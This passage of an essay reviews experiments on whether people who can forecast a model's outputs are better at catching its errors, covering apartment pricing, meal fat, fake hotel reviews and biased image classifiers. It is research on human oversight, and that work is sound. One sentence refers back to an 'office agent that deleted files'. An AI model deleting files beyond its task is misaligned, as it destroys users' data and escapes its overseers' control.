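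More importantly, people who saw a formula now corrected the model's prices for the odd apartments about as much as people who did not see one (*p* = 0.337 for the two-bathroom apartment and 0.847 for the three-bathroom one).

The researchers collected every first estimate before introducing the model because of what happened in an earlier pilot. In that pilot, participants priced one apartment, saw the model and its price for that apartment, revised their estimate and moved on to the next. People with the visible two-feature model soon began giving first estimates closer to the model's prices than other people's were, although they had not yet seen those prices (*t*(239) = −3.42, *p* < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these people had learned the model's amounts per bathroom and per square foot and started using them to price apartments themselves.

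If so, learning to forecast the model changed what people believed about the apartments. That helps with ordinary apartments, because the model prices them better than most people do. But it also makes the model's errors harder to catch, because someone who has adopted the formula no longer has an independent judgment to check it against. She may well accept the formula's assumption that the third bathroom adds as much value as the first.

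### Why seeing the formula might hide an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the results mainly to information overload. A screen that shows an apartment's features and the amounts the model attaches to them contains a lot of numbers, and people who are busy with those numbers may not notice that the apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. They mean visual overload, which affects what people attend to on a display. In the third experiment, people had already studied each apartment before they saw a formula, which may be why the formula did less harm.

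The other part is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen or given. In the first two experiments, participants set their final price with their own forecast of the model's price still on the screen. An accurate forecast of an inflated price is itself inflated. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they forecast lower prices than it gave. A simulation test counts these forecasts as failures, but they reflected a sound view of the apartment and may have held down people's final prices.

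The fourth experiment tested the account with 800 new participants, who all had the two-feature model with its formula either visible or hidden. The researchers dropped the forecasting step to remove the anchor. Participants saw the three-bathroom apartment again, along with an even stranger one that had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million before rounding. Half the participants saw a red message above each of these apartments pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and another below asking them to consider it.

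Without the messages, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who did not, as before, for both the 726-square-foot apartment (*t*(393) = −3.65, *p* < 0.001) and the 350-square-foot one (*t*(395) = −3.51, *p* < 0.001). With the messages, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment (*p* = 0.996) and was no longer significant for the smaller one (*p* = 0.101). The messages also led to bigger corrections overall (*p* < 0.001 for both apartments). They drew attention to a fact about the apartment that had been on the screen all along, and gave no new information about the model.

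This is good evidence that people overlooked the layout when they could see the formula, but weaker evidence that the amount of information was the reason. The two-feature formula adds only three numbers to the screen and the eight-feature one adds many more, so if overload were the only cause, people who saw the eight-feature formula should have made the worst corrections. In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula priced the three-bathroom apartment closest to the model's price. Anchoring could explain that, but the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which removed the forecast meant to serve as the anchor. The formula may instead have persuaded people. A price of $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment looks absurd until one sees that the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom. The messages would have countered that too, since they asked people to allow for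 the layout as well as notice it. The researchers did not record how participants reasoned, and they describe overload only as the apparent cause.

The case for overload is stronger elsewhere. In a later analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, people who saw the eight-feature formula forecast the model worst, followed it least closely on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in their own prices. The last two differences were small, and the formula may also have put people off because it subtracted money for each additional room. The subtraction allowed for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but the researchers acknowledge that it could have looked like a mistake.

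### Averages over groups and people without expertise

These results are group averages. The visible two-feature group forecast the model best and barely corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment, but its best forecasters may not have been the ones who corrected least. The people who worked out the model's price may also have noticed the layout, while others in the group glanced at the formula, guessed roughly and accepted whatever the model gave. It is equally possible that the best forecasters did correct least. One could test this by comparing each participant's simulation error on the ordinary apartments with how far below $1.5 million they priced the three-bathroom one. The paper does not report this comparison, but the researchers have published their data and code, so anyone could check.

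The experiments also varied what people saw rather than varying their forecasting skill directly. This affected people's forecasts and probably other things, including where they looked. In the first two experiments, everyone with a model had to forecast its price before seeing it, and that task may itself direct people's attention. The experiments do show that a simpler and more open presentation can improve people's forecasts while their decisions are no better on ordinary cases and worse on unusual ones.

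The evidence on unusual cases comes from three apartments, two of them invented, and from people working briefly for a flat fee of $1 to $2.50. Real-estate agents would probably have questioned the third bathroom whether or not they could see a formula. The model was also very simple. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expect that results might differ with experts, other kinds of model, or other fields such as medicine or lending.

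The researchers themselves did better than the participants at finding where the model would fail. To create the odd apartments, they looked at the model's formula, saw that it would keep adding $350,000 for each bathroom however small the apartment was, and designed layouts it was bound to misprice. They note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. Participants who saw the two-feature model had the same formula, but the researchers were looking for its mistakes and already knew that nobody pays an extra $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

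## Fat in meals: equal forecasts, unequal decisions

In the apartment experiments, a clearer view of the model improved people's forecasts of its behavior but did little for their own price estimates. Buçinca and colleagues found roughly the reverse in an experiment about food. People forecast an AI's behavior equally well with either of two kinds of explanation, but one kind left them better at catching its mistakes. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that forecasting is a misleading proxy for decisions.

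### The same plates with two different questions

The AI had to decide from a photograph whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of a meal's nutrients. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose which meals it got wrong, and they made it right on 75% of the meals.

It came with two kinds of explanation. The example-based kind showed photographs of four other plates that the AI classed as similar. The rule-based kind listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized, and the viewer had to apply general facts, such as bacon being fatty, to the plate. Both could reveal a mistake. In one case, the four example photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the AI had listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

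One group of American workers on Mechanical Turk forecast the AI's answers. For each of 24 plates, they saw the photograph, an explanation and the plate's true fat content, and said what the AI would decide. The explanation was a set of examples for half of the plates and a list of ingredients for the other half. The researchers analyzed answers from 183 people, after dropping 17 who failed simple checks such as naming the color of the sky.

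After similar exclusions, a second group of 102 workers judged the same plates themselves, without seeing the true fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation (again half of each kind), 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help from the AI.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting: correct forecasts, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Forecasting: correct forecasts, AI wrong | 40% | 41% |
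| Forecasting: average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Forecasting: share preferring this version | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct decisions, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct decisions, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: share preferring this version | 37% | 63% |

The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to people's forecasts, either overall or on the plates the AI got wrong. It also made no detectable difference to their decisions when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people whose explanations used examples gave the correct answer 15 percentage points more often (*F*(1, 64) = 7.02, *p* = 0.01).

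### What the extra caught errors were worth

People without help answered 46% of the questions correctly, no better than chance. The AI's recommendations raised this to 72%, and people who also saw explanations did better than those who saw only recommendations (74% versus 68%, *p* = 0.02). Even so, anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

That comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. Since there were only two possible answers, every disagreement with the AI was an override, so the table also shows how people deferred. Take 100 plates, with the AI wrong on 25. People with examples would accept about 9 of the wrong recommendations and override about 17 of the right ones. With ingredient lists they would accept 13 wrong ones and override about 14 right ones. Now suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation costs 2 and overriding a right one costs 1, as it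 might for someone whose doctor has told him to avoid fat. The total cost is then about 35 with examples and 40 with ingredient lists. Accepting everything would cost 50, and overriding everything would cost 75. People's judgment was worth having in this case, and examples made it worth somewhat more. (The difference in overriding right recommendations could easily be chance, so the true advantage of examples may be larger or smaller.)

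A developer who had run only the forecasting test would have had no reason, based on accuracy, to choose one explanation over the other, so preferences would have settled the choice. Forecasters preferred and trusted the version with examples, but deciders preferred and trusted the version with ingredient lists, even though they caught the AI's mistakes less often with it. The forecasters therefore preferred the version that was better for catching errors, but this may have been luck, since they never had to use either version to make a decision.

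### How solid the contrast is

Each forecaster saw only six AI errors, three with each kind of explanation. If the decision task had the same number, as its similar set-up suggests, the 15-point gap is based on about 195 judgments for each kind of explanation, all from 65 people. I calculate from the reported statistic that the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, so the true gap could be as small as 4 points.

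The study found no difference in forecasting, but it could have missed a small one. If forecasters' answers varied about as much as deciders', the margin of error for the forecasts on AI errors would be around 7 points. With 183 people, a gap of 15 points would probably have shown up, but a gap of 4 or 5 could have gone unnoticed. The data therefore support only the claim that examples helped much less with forecasting AI errors than with deciding about them, if they helped with forecasting at all.

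Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up. They report that the main results matched in statistical significance, but they give no figures for the repeats. The repeats make it less likely that the gap in decisions was a fluke, or that a large gap in forecasting went undetected.

Different people did the forecasting and decision tasks, so even repeating the experiment could not show whether the best forecasters would also have been the best at catching errors. Pay and task length also differed, with forecasters earning $2 for about seven minutes and deciders $5 for about ten. The experiment compares explanations, and it shows that a forecasting test can miss a difference between two explanations that matters to the people who use them.

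### A forecaster has to study the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues think attention is the main reason for the mismatch. A forecaster has to work out the AI's answer without seeing it, and the explanation is the best clue. A decider already has a recommendation and can accept it without reading further. In their view, this also explains the reversal in trust. Forecasters found the ingredient lists more demanding and held that against them. Deciders may have accepted the recommendation to avoid the effort, or taken a demanding explanation as a sign of a competent AI. The experiment did not measure how long anyone looked at an explanation, so this remains a conjecture.

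A small follow-up offers some support. In it, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Their opinions resembled the forecasters'. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Only 37% of the online deciders preferred the examples, and at that rate eight or more of 11 people would prefer them only about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people study them, as forecasting does. But graduate students in a laboratory differ from online workers in other ways too, and might have preferred the examples even without thinking aloud.

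Many of the session's eleven participants said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed more often with wrong recommendations that came with examples. Sometimes they did not notice that the example photographs showed a different food, and sometimes they thought it similar enough. Evidently, people can pay attention to an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Later experiments, also on decisions about food, provide better evidence on attention. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fiber. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being fatty, came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second sometimes came with an AI's help, and the third tested what they had learned. Gajos and Mamykina used learning to measure attention,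 since people are unlikely to remember an explanation they have not thought about.

When the AI gave both a recommendation and an explanation, people made better choices on the spot but learned no more than when they were only told whether their own answer was right. When it gave only the explanation, they made better choices and also learned more. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a rise to a perfect score, they gained 0.34, against 0.14 with simple feedback (*p* = 0.0007), and the result held up when the experiment was repeated. Someone who gets only an explanation is in much the same position as a forecaster, while someone who also gets an answer is in that of a decider. However, arrows on the screen may have directed people's attention, because they pointed to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended answer when there was one. The AI was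 also always right, so the experiments did not test whether people could catch its errors.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this. Its 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it, with help from an AI that sometimes failed to recognize that ingredient. On those meals, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation from the start found it 8% of the time. Participants who had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it found the ingredient 27% of the time. Making people think therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the suggestion was shown from the start.

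People may also read some explanations less carefully than others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants' attention depended on how surprising an explanation was. Plausible errors are therefore the dangerous ones for an overseer, who is likely to look again at a list that names bacon on a plate of apples but may not question one that names low-fat yogurt for a bowl of sour cream. Forecasting tests hide this problem because every question requires participants to use the explanation.

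### The fat content was already on the screen

A second difference between the tasks is that forecasters were told how much fat was on the plate, while deciders had to find that out. This difference would remain even if deciders studied every explanation closely.

Suppose the question about the plate of apples and beets is whether fat makes up at least 30% of the nutrients. The forecaster sees that the true figure is far lower, reads "avocados" and "bacon" in the AI's list, and concludes that the AI will wrongly say yes. She can get this right without looking at the photograph. The decider sees a recommendation of "yes" and the same list. To override the recommendation, he has to recognize the apples and beets in the photograph and know that they contain very little fat.

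In the earlier notation, the forecaster is given the right answer, *f*, and must predict the AI's output, *g*, while the decider is given *g* and must work out *f*. With only two possible answers, both are in effect being asked whether the AI is wrong about this plate, but the forecaster already has the right answer, which the decider finds hard to work out. The forecaster needs the explanation to indicate what the AI will say. The decider needs it to indicate that the AI has misread the plate, and then needs enough knowledge of food to correct the mistake. An explanation can be good for one task and poor for the other. Photographs of fries beside a photograph of churros make a misreading visible, which may be why examples helped deciders but not forecasters.

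Buçinca and colleagues displayed the fat content so that the forecasting task would measure how well people understood the AI, regardless of what they knew about nutrition. Like Bin Rawshan and colleagues' unlabeled mushrooms, this kept people's knowledge of food out of the forecasting score, but people making the decisions needed that knowledge to catch the AI's errors.

Showing forecasters the true answer also weakens the forecasting result. The AI was right 75% of the time, so a forecaster could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer. The forecasters averaged 64%. They scored about 72% when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong, so they neither relied on the true answer throughout nor used the explanations well enough to foresee most of the errors. Because they did worse with either explanation than they could have done with none, the tie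 between the two is weak evidence that the explanations convey the AI's behavior equally well. In a balanced test like Hase and Bansal's, with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, always predicting the true answer would have scored only 50%, though knowing it would still have helped.

An experiment could distinguish the two accounts of the mismatch. If attention alone explains it, the gap between examples and ingredient lists should shrink once deciders have to study every explanation. If the missing fat content matters too, some of the gap should remain, because even a careful decider has to work out what is in the meal. *To Trust or to Think* made people slow down but gave them only one style of explanation, and the think-aloud study included both styles but had only 11 participants.

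## Deceptive hotel reviews: an overseer who does not know the right answer

Fake hotel reviews are much harder to judge than photographs of meals, where people who look closely can usually recognize some of the food and so have a chance of catching an AI's mistake. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine TripAdvisor reviews, and Mechanical Turk workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. Participants judged 20 reviews each and, without help, got 51.1% right, about chance. A simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in a review, got 87% right.

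Other groups saw the classifier's verdict, some of them with further information.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict, with the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the classifier is right about 87% of the time | 74.6% |

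Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 87%, well ahead of the best group. If missing a fake is as bad as rejecting a genuine review, an overseer who cannot spot fakes should accept every verdict. To know this, she needs the classifier's record, which she would not learn by forecasting its verdicts. The record also has limits, because, as Lai and Tan point out, a cheat could copy a genuine review word for word, and nobody could detect that fake from its text.

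### Two theorems about explanations

Chen and colleagues separate tasks in which people know the right answer from tasks in which they don't, following *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020). In an emulation task, people's judgments define the right answer, as when they label photographs for a model to learn from. In a discovery task, the answer depends on events, such as whether a defendant went on to commit another crime or whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel. A model may then find patterns people don't know about. Most tasks fall somewhere in between. For example, a model that imitates expert doctors may show a novice something new.

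Chen and colleagues ask what an explanation derived from the model alone, such as a list of the classifier's most heavily weighted words, can add. They draw a diagram of causal influences and check whether any path leads from the explanation to what the overseer wants to know.

Theorem 1 covers an overseer who has not seen the model's output. Her forecast and the actual output both depend on the review, but nothing else connects them. An explanation adds a connection because it comes from the same model that produces the output, so it can make her forecasts more accurate even if she knows nothing about the task.

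Theorem 2 shows that once an overseer has seen the output, an explanation that comes from the model alone cannot improve her knowledge of the right answer, or of whether the output is wrong, unless she has some task knowledge. Given the review and the model, the explanation carries no further information about whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. Chen and colleagues also assume that the output is the model's best guess, so the explanation can't contain a better one. Someone who knows nothing about the task can then do no better than accept the output, so an overseer and a model together cannot outperform the model alone on a discovery task unless the overseer knows something relevant. In an emulation task, explaining a visible output adds nothing either, because the overseer already knows the right answer and can compare the output with it.

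Their example is an alien who reads no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball" whenever the model chooses sports, the alien can learn to forecast that choice. But it still doesn't know what makes a text about sports, so it can't tell when the model has chosen the wrong topic.

### What "Chicago" tells an overseer

The hotel classifier treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. According to Lai and colleagues, people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while guests who stayed there mention more specific places. An overseer who keeps seeing the word highlighted can learn to predict the classifier's verdicts better. Whether she should accept a verdict based on that word depends on what else she knows.

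If she thinks the name of the city can't matter, she will distrust such verdicts. Chen and colleagues give this as an example of a human intuition that could expose a model's errors. But within this collection the word is a useful clue, so her intuition would lead her to override verdicts that are mostly right. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the highlighting could lead her to work out why the clue works. She could then apply what she learned about fake reviews to a hotel in Boston, where a forger would be more likely to write "Boston". The classifier highlights the same word in both cases, so whether she wrongly overrides it or learns from it depends on her own ideas about how people write when they make things up.

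Lai and colleagues tried to teach people such patterns before the test. Some participants read guidelines drawn from research papers, for example that fake reviews mention husbands and vacations more often and genuine ones mention bathrooms and location more often. Others studied ten reviews with the classifier's predictions shown and its most important words highlighted. Working without the classifier afterwards, people got about 60% right, compared with 86.3% for the version of the classifier in this study. People did better with training than without it, significantly so for two kinds of tutorial, but no kind was significantly better than the others.

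This suggests a use for forecasting that Theorem 2 does not rule out. A person who could forecast every verdict could give the classifier's answers as her own and be right about 86% of the time. Since she could otherwise only guess, learning to imitate the classifier would be very useful whenever it was not available.

### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 2 applies only to explanations that come from the model alone, and many useful explanations draw on other information. The pairs of similar reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment came with their true labels, which gave information about the right answer. Chen and colleagues suggest deliberately adding information about the model's errors, for example by telling people that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word.

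Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, tested a more elaborate version. They adapted SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's prediction among the features behind it, to show which features contain useful information that people's own decisions miss. The calculation requires a record of people's decisions and of the true outcomes. In an online experiment, people who saw the adapted explanation alongside ordinary SHAP improved more on their unaided decisions than people who saw ordinary SHAP alone. This is consistent with Theorem 2, since the adapted explanation contains information from outside the model.

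Assuming that the output is the model's best guess does not establish how likely it is to be right. Suppose the classifier labels two reviews as fake, and its scores correspond to a 55% chance of being right about one and a 95% chance for the other. "Fake" is the best guess for both. If deleting a genuine review is four times as bad as leaving a fake one up, then by the rule from the opening section the overseer should accept the verdict only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right, so she should delete only the second review. An explanation that reveals the score would help her even if she could not read the reviews, provided she knows that the scores are reliable. Theorem 2 is well supported as a claim about which answer is more likely, but less so as a claim about knowing how likely the model is to be wrong.

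The theorems also describe what people could achieve if they used what they saw rationally. Real people don't always accept the verdicts of a classifier that is much better than they are, so an explanation could change their decisions for reasons unrelated to its content.

### An experiment with the feature names removed

Chen and colleagues tested how people without task knowledge respond to explanations. Participants judged from a profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a simulated model. In every profile, age and education suggested opposite answers, as with a 24-year-old with a master's degree or a 47-year-old who had finished only middle school. The model gave a prediction and highlighted either age or education as its main reason.

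One group of 136 participants saw the names of the features, while another 106 saw only "feature A" and "feature B" with numbers such as 0.85 and 0.10. The second group had little basis for judging the prediction, much like the students who sorted mushrooms into "Type 1" and "Type 2". Half of the model's predictions fitted the idea that better-educated people earn more and half contradicted it, so someone who always judged by education would agree with the model half the time.

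Chen and colleagues report that people who saw the anonymous features agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the others (*t* = 7.29, *p* < 0.001). They conclude that people tend to follow a model when they have no intuitions of their own. However, in an appendix that lists results by profile type, the anonymous group's agreement ranges from 39% to 49% and averages 45%. Each participant judged one profile of each type, so the two averages should match. If the appendix is right, the anonymous group agreed with the model less often than the others did. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so this result is weak evidence.

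Another comparison does not depend on the disputed figure. Among participants who could see the feature names, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. They accepted predictions that agreed with their view of education 90.71% of the time when the highlighting pointed to education, and accepted the same predictions 83.57% of the time when it pointed to age (*p* = 0.017). The explanation could affect their decisions because they had a view about what mattered.

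The profiles were made up and had no true incomes, so the experiment measured agreement and could not show whether anyone's judgment improved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. It is better evidence that people use explanations to check a model against their own beliefs, which helps only if those beliefs are sound.

### An ideal reasoner gains nothing either

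The alien gets no help from an explanation because it knows too little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reaches a similar result for an overseer who knows as much as possible. This ideal reasoner knows how often each combination of review, verdict and true answer occurs. She updates her beliefs correctly on everything she sees and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

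Let *R* stand for her expected payoff given the information in brackets. Proposition 1 states that

*R*(review, verdict, explanation) = *R*(review, verdict).

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone could produce one piece of information from another without knowing the true answer, the derived piece can't be more useful than the original for any decision. An explanation is a function of the review and the verdict, so the ideal reasoner could work it out herself, and seeing it doesn't help her. It can't hurt her either, since she can ignore it. By the same argument, if she already has everything the model took into account, the verdict adds nothing to what she knows.

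Explanations may still help, but only because people fall short of this ideal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways they do. Some people take in the evidence only imprecisely. A reader who could never work out the statistical significance of every word in a long review may be able to use ten highlighted words. Others understand the evidence but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them judge whether the model's verdict is right by showing whether its reasons resemble their own.

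A person who knows nothing about how reviews, verdicts and true answers are related is in the alien's position. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an explanation would help such a person only if it contained direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the verdict is right. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

Real overseers fall between the two results. At one extreme, people have no relevant knowledge to connect an explanation to, and at the other, an explanation contains nothing new to them. Explanations can improve the judgment of people in between, who have some relevant knowledge but don't apply all of it without help. A forecasting score does not show where between these extremes an overseer falls.

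### Why random highlighting helped

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalyzed two earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's. They compared the accuracy of people who saw a verdict and an explanation with the accuracy of people who saw only the verdict. The version with random highlighting marked as many words as usual, but they were chosen by chance.

| Explanation of a hotel review's verdict | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
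|---|---|---|
| The most heavily weighted words, highlighted | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Randomly chosen words, highlighted | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were favorable, which most readers can do well without help. None of the four kinds of explanation improved accuracy by more than 0.01, and for beer reviews the changes ranged from 0.00 to −0.02. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that these explanations contained little useful information that people's own judgments missed. They suggest testing people without explanations first, which would have shown that there was little to gain.

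The hotel reviews left much more room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate that the highlighted words and the similar reviews contained between a quarter and two-fifths of the useful information that people's unaided judgments missed. (These estimates are rough because the researchers had to recreate the explanations and group similar texts to calculate them.) But people gained seven points from random highlighting, which contained no information about the classifier or the review. They gained only three more points from the real highlighting, a difference that could be due to chance.

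Random highlighting most likely helped by making people follow the classifier more often. Let *F* be the share of verdicts that people follow. If they choose which ones to follow without any idea of which are right, their accuracy is

0.87*F* + 0.13(1 − *F*),

so every ten extra points of following add 7.4 points of accuracy. Lai and Tan found that people followed 78.7% of the verdicts when they saw the real highlighting. At that rate, following verdicts blindly would make them right 71.2% of the time, and they were actually right 72.5% of the time. Nearly all of their accuracy came from how often they followed the classifier, and very little from choosing when to.

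With random highlighting, people followed 73.4% of the verdicts, five points fewer than with the real highlights (*p* < 0.001). Lai and Tan take this as a sign that people found valuable information in the real highlights. That is possible, but the same figures imply that people who saw the real highlights followed about 79% of the right verdicts and about 74% of the wrong ones, a gap that Lai and Tan report was not statistically significant. The real highlights were more persuasive than the random ones, but there is little evidence that they helped people recognize errors.

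People also followed the classifier more when the screen listed its accuracy as about 50% than when it gave no figure, even though 50% is no better than guessing on this task. The effect faded when the message also explained that this meant being right 5 times out of 10. So the mere presence of extra detail may influence people, at least when they don't stop to think about what it means.

This kind of persuasion happened to help because the classifier was much more accurate than the people were. Had it been right only 40% of the time, each ten-point increase in how often they followed it would have lowered their accuracy by two points. An experiment that measures only whether people decide better with an explanation cannot distinguish an overseer who has learned to recognize errors from one who has become more obedient. Forecasting scores, meanwhile, can rise without any change in the quality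 of people's decisions. Measuring how often people reject wrong outputs and how often they keep right ones avoids both problems.

### Is forecasting a minimal requirement?

The wavy-curve experiment by Baer and colleagues tested forecasting by people with no task knowledge, and it varied the accuracy of the highlighting between groups. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the region that determined the AI's answer. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Everyone practiced on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then forecast its answers on 20 more without feedback.

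| Share of highlighting in the right place | Average share of correct forecasts | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of forecasts right. Forecasts were clearly worse when 70% or 55% of the highlighting was in the right place than when all of it was. The result at 85% was inconclusive, since the true loss of accuracy could be anything from nothing to about 15 points. Forecasts were not detectably worse at 55% than at 70%, and the data rule out a drop of ten points or more. People's accuracy varied widely with the more accurate highlighting, but when 70% or less of it was in the right place, nobody got more than 75% of forecasts right.

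These results fit Theorem 1. People who knew nothing about the curves could still learn to forecast the AI from explanations that described it accurately. The study had no group without highlighting, but the groups with badly placed highlighting got the same feedback and stayed close to chance, so people probably learned from the accurate highlighting rather than from feedback alone. They were worse at noticing when they had failed to learn. In the group at 70%, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group at 55%, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlighting.

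Randomly highlighting words in hotel reviews is a counterexample to Baer and colleagues' claim, taken literally, that forecasting is a minimal requirement. The highlighting could not have helped anyone forecast the classifier, but it improved people's decisions by seven points. This objection isn't very damaging, because Baer and colleagues are interested in explanations that improve understanding, and the random highlighting only made people more willing to agree with the classifier.

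A more serious difficulty is that the experiment removes the knowledge most likely to make explanations useful. If Chen and colleagues are right, an explanation helps an overseer catch errors when she can compare it with something she knows about the task. An experiment that rules out such knowledge may measure forecasting well, but an explanation that fails there may still be useful elsewhere. Suppose a system highlights the suspicious area of a chest X-ray, but the highlighting is shifted so that only 70% of it falls on that area. A radiologist would probably still look in the right place and recognize a tumor if there was one. Baer and colleagues' participants could not correct for the shift because they did not know what they were looking for.

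The example photographs in the meals experiment and the red messages about odd apartments probably also worked by drawing on what people already knew about food and housing. The messages served a purpose that people often want explanations to serve, even if one might not call them explanations.

The claim is more convincing when an overseer uses an explanation to judge the model's reasoning. If the highlighting shows the wrong words, she may override a sound verdict because of a reason the classifier never relied on, or accept a bad one because the highlighted words look sensible. A forecasting test could expose such inaccurate explanations before anyone relies on them. It could also help before an overseer grants a standing permission.

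Passing a forecasting test would not be enough on a task like spotting fake reviews. An overseer might study the highlighted words until she could forecast every verdict, and so give the same answer as the classifier on every review, including the 13% it gets wrong. To identify any of those errors, she would need another source of knowledge, such as a booking record or a better idea of how people write about hotels they have never visited.

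## Biased classifiers and known blind spots: where forecasting and deciding go together

People usually know the right answer when a classifier labels photographs of familiar animals, so they can forecast its errors as well as its verdicts. If someone can tell a husky from a wolf and forecasts that the classifier will call this husky a wolf, she has also forecast an error. She can't do this with hotel reviews, even if she can forecast the classifier's verdicts, because she doesn't know which reviews are fake.

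### Huskies on snow

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people learned to forecast the outputs of three image classifiers. The researchers deliberately biased the first by training it on photographs in which the background revealed the correct label, so it relied on snow or grass instead of the animal.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs and then forecast its output on seven new ones. Six groups also saw heatmaps on the practice photographs marking the areas that had counted most toward the output, with a different heatmap method for each group. A seventh group saw heatmaps of whatever catches the eye in a photograph, computed without the classifier, and the eighth saw none. Participants never saw the true labels, and they saw no heatmaps while forecasting. The researchers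 chose photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a participant who always forecast the correct animal would score 50%.

About 240 people took part for each classifier. These are their average scores over the three rounds.

| Classifier | Correct forecasts, no heatmaps | Correct forecasts, most helpful heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% |
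| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% |

For the huskies and wolves, three of the six methods were clearly better than no heatmaps, and the best, Grad-CAM, was better by 20 points (*p* < 0.001). People did slightly worse with the eye-catching heatmaps than with none. Random highlighting had improved people's judgments of hotel reviews, probably by making them follow the classifier more often, but a forecaster can't do that because she isn't shown the classifier's verdict.

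For a viewer who always names the animal correctly, the share of photographs on which she can say in advance whether the classifier will err is equal to her simulation score, because there are only two possible answers. If she names the animal correctly on a share *p* of the photographs and forecasts the classifier correctly on a share *s*, and her two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the share becomes

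*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

With *p* at 95%, she would classify 79% of the photographs correctly if she forecast as well as the Grad-CAM group, and 61% if she forecast as well as the group without heatmaps. With *p* at 50%, she would classify half of them correctly however well she forecast.

This step is an inference, since Colin and colleagues never asked participants which outputs were wrong or whether they would rely on the classifier. An earlier experiment with similar photographs came closer, because its participants said whether they trusted the classifier before and after seeing explanations. The explanations helped them notice the bias.

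As with the office agent that deleted files, foreseeing the errors matters mainly to someone who has to decide in advance. A sheep farmer, for example, might want a camera to sound an alarm for wolves so that he doesn't have to check each picture. If he knows that the classifier labels animals by the background, he can expect false alarms when his husky crosses the snow and no alarm when a wolf crosses the grass. Since losing sheep is worse than walking to the field for nothing, he might rely on the camera in winter and keep watch himself in summer.

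In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reused the design with 465 participants and found a gain of similar size from a newer explanation method. The method blurs part of an image to check whether this switches off an internal feature the classifier relied on, and it shows people only the regions that pass the check. Forecasts of the husky classifier averaged 85% correct with the method and 68% without explanations (*p* = 0.03).

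### Leaves and foxes

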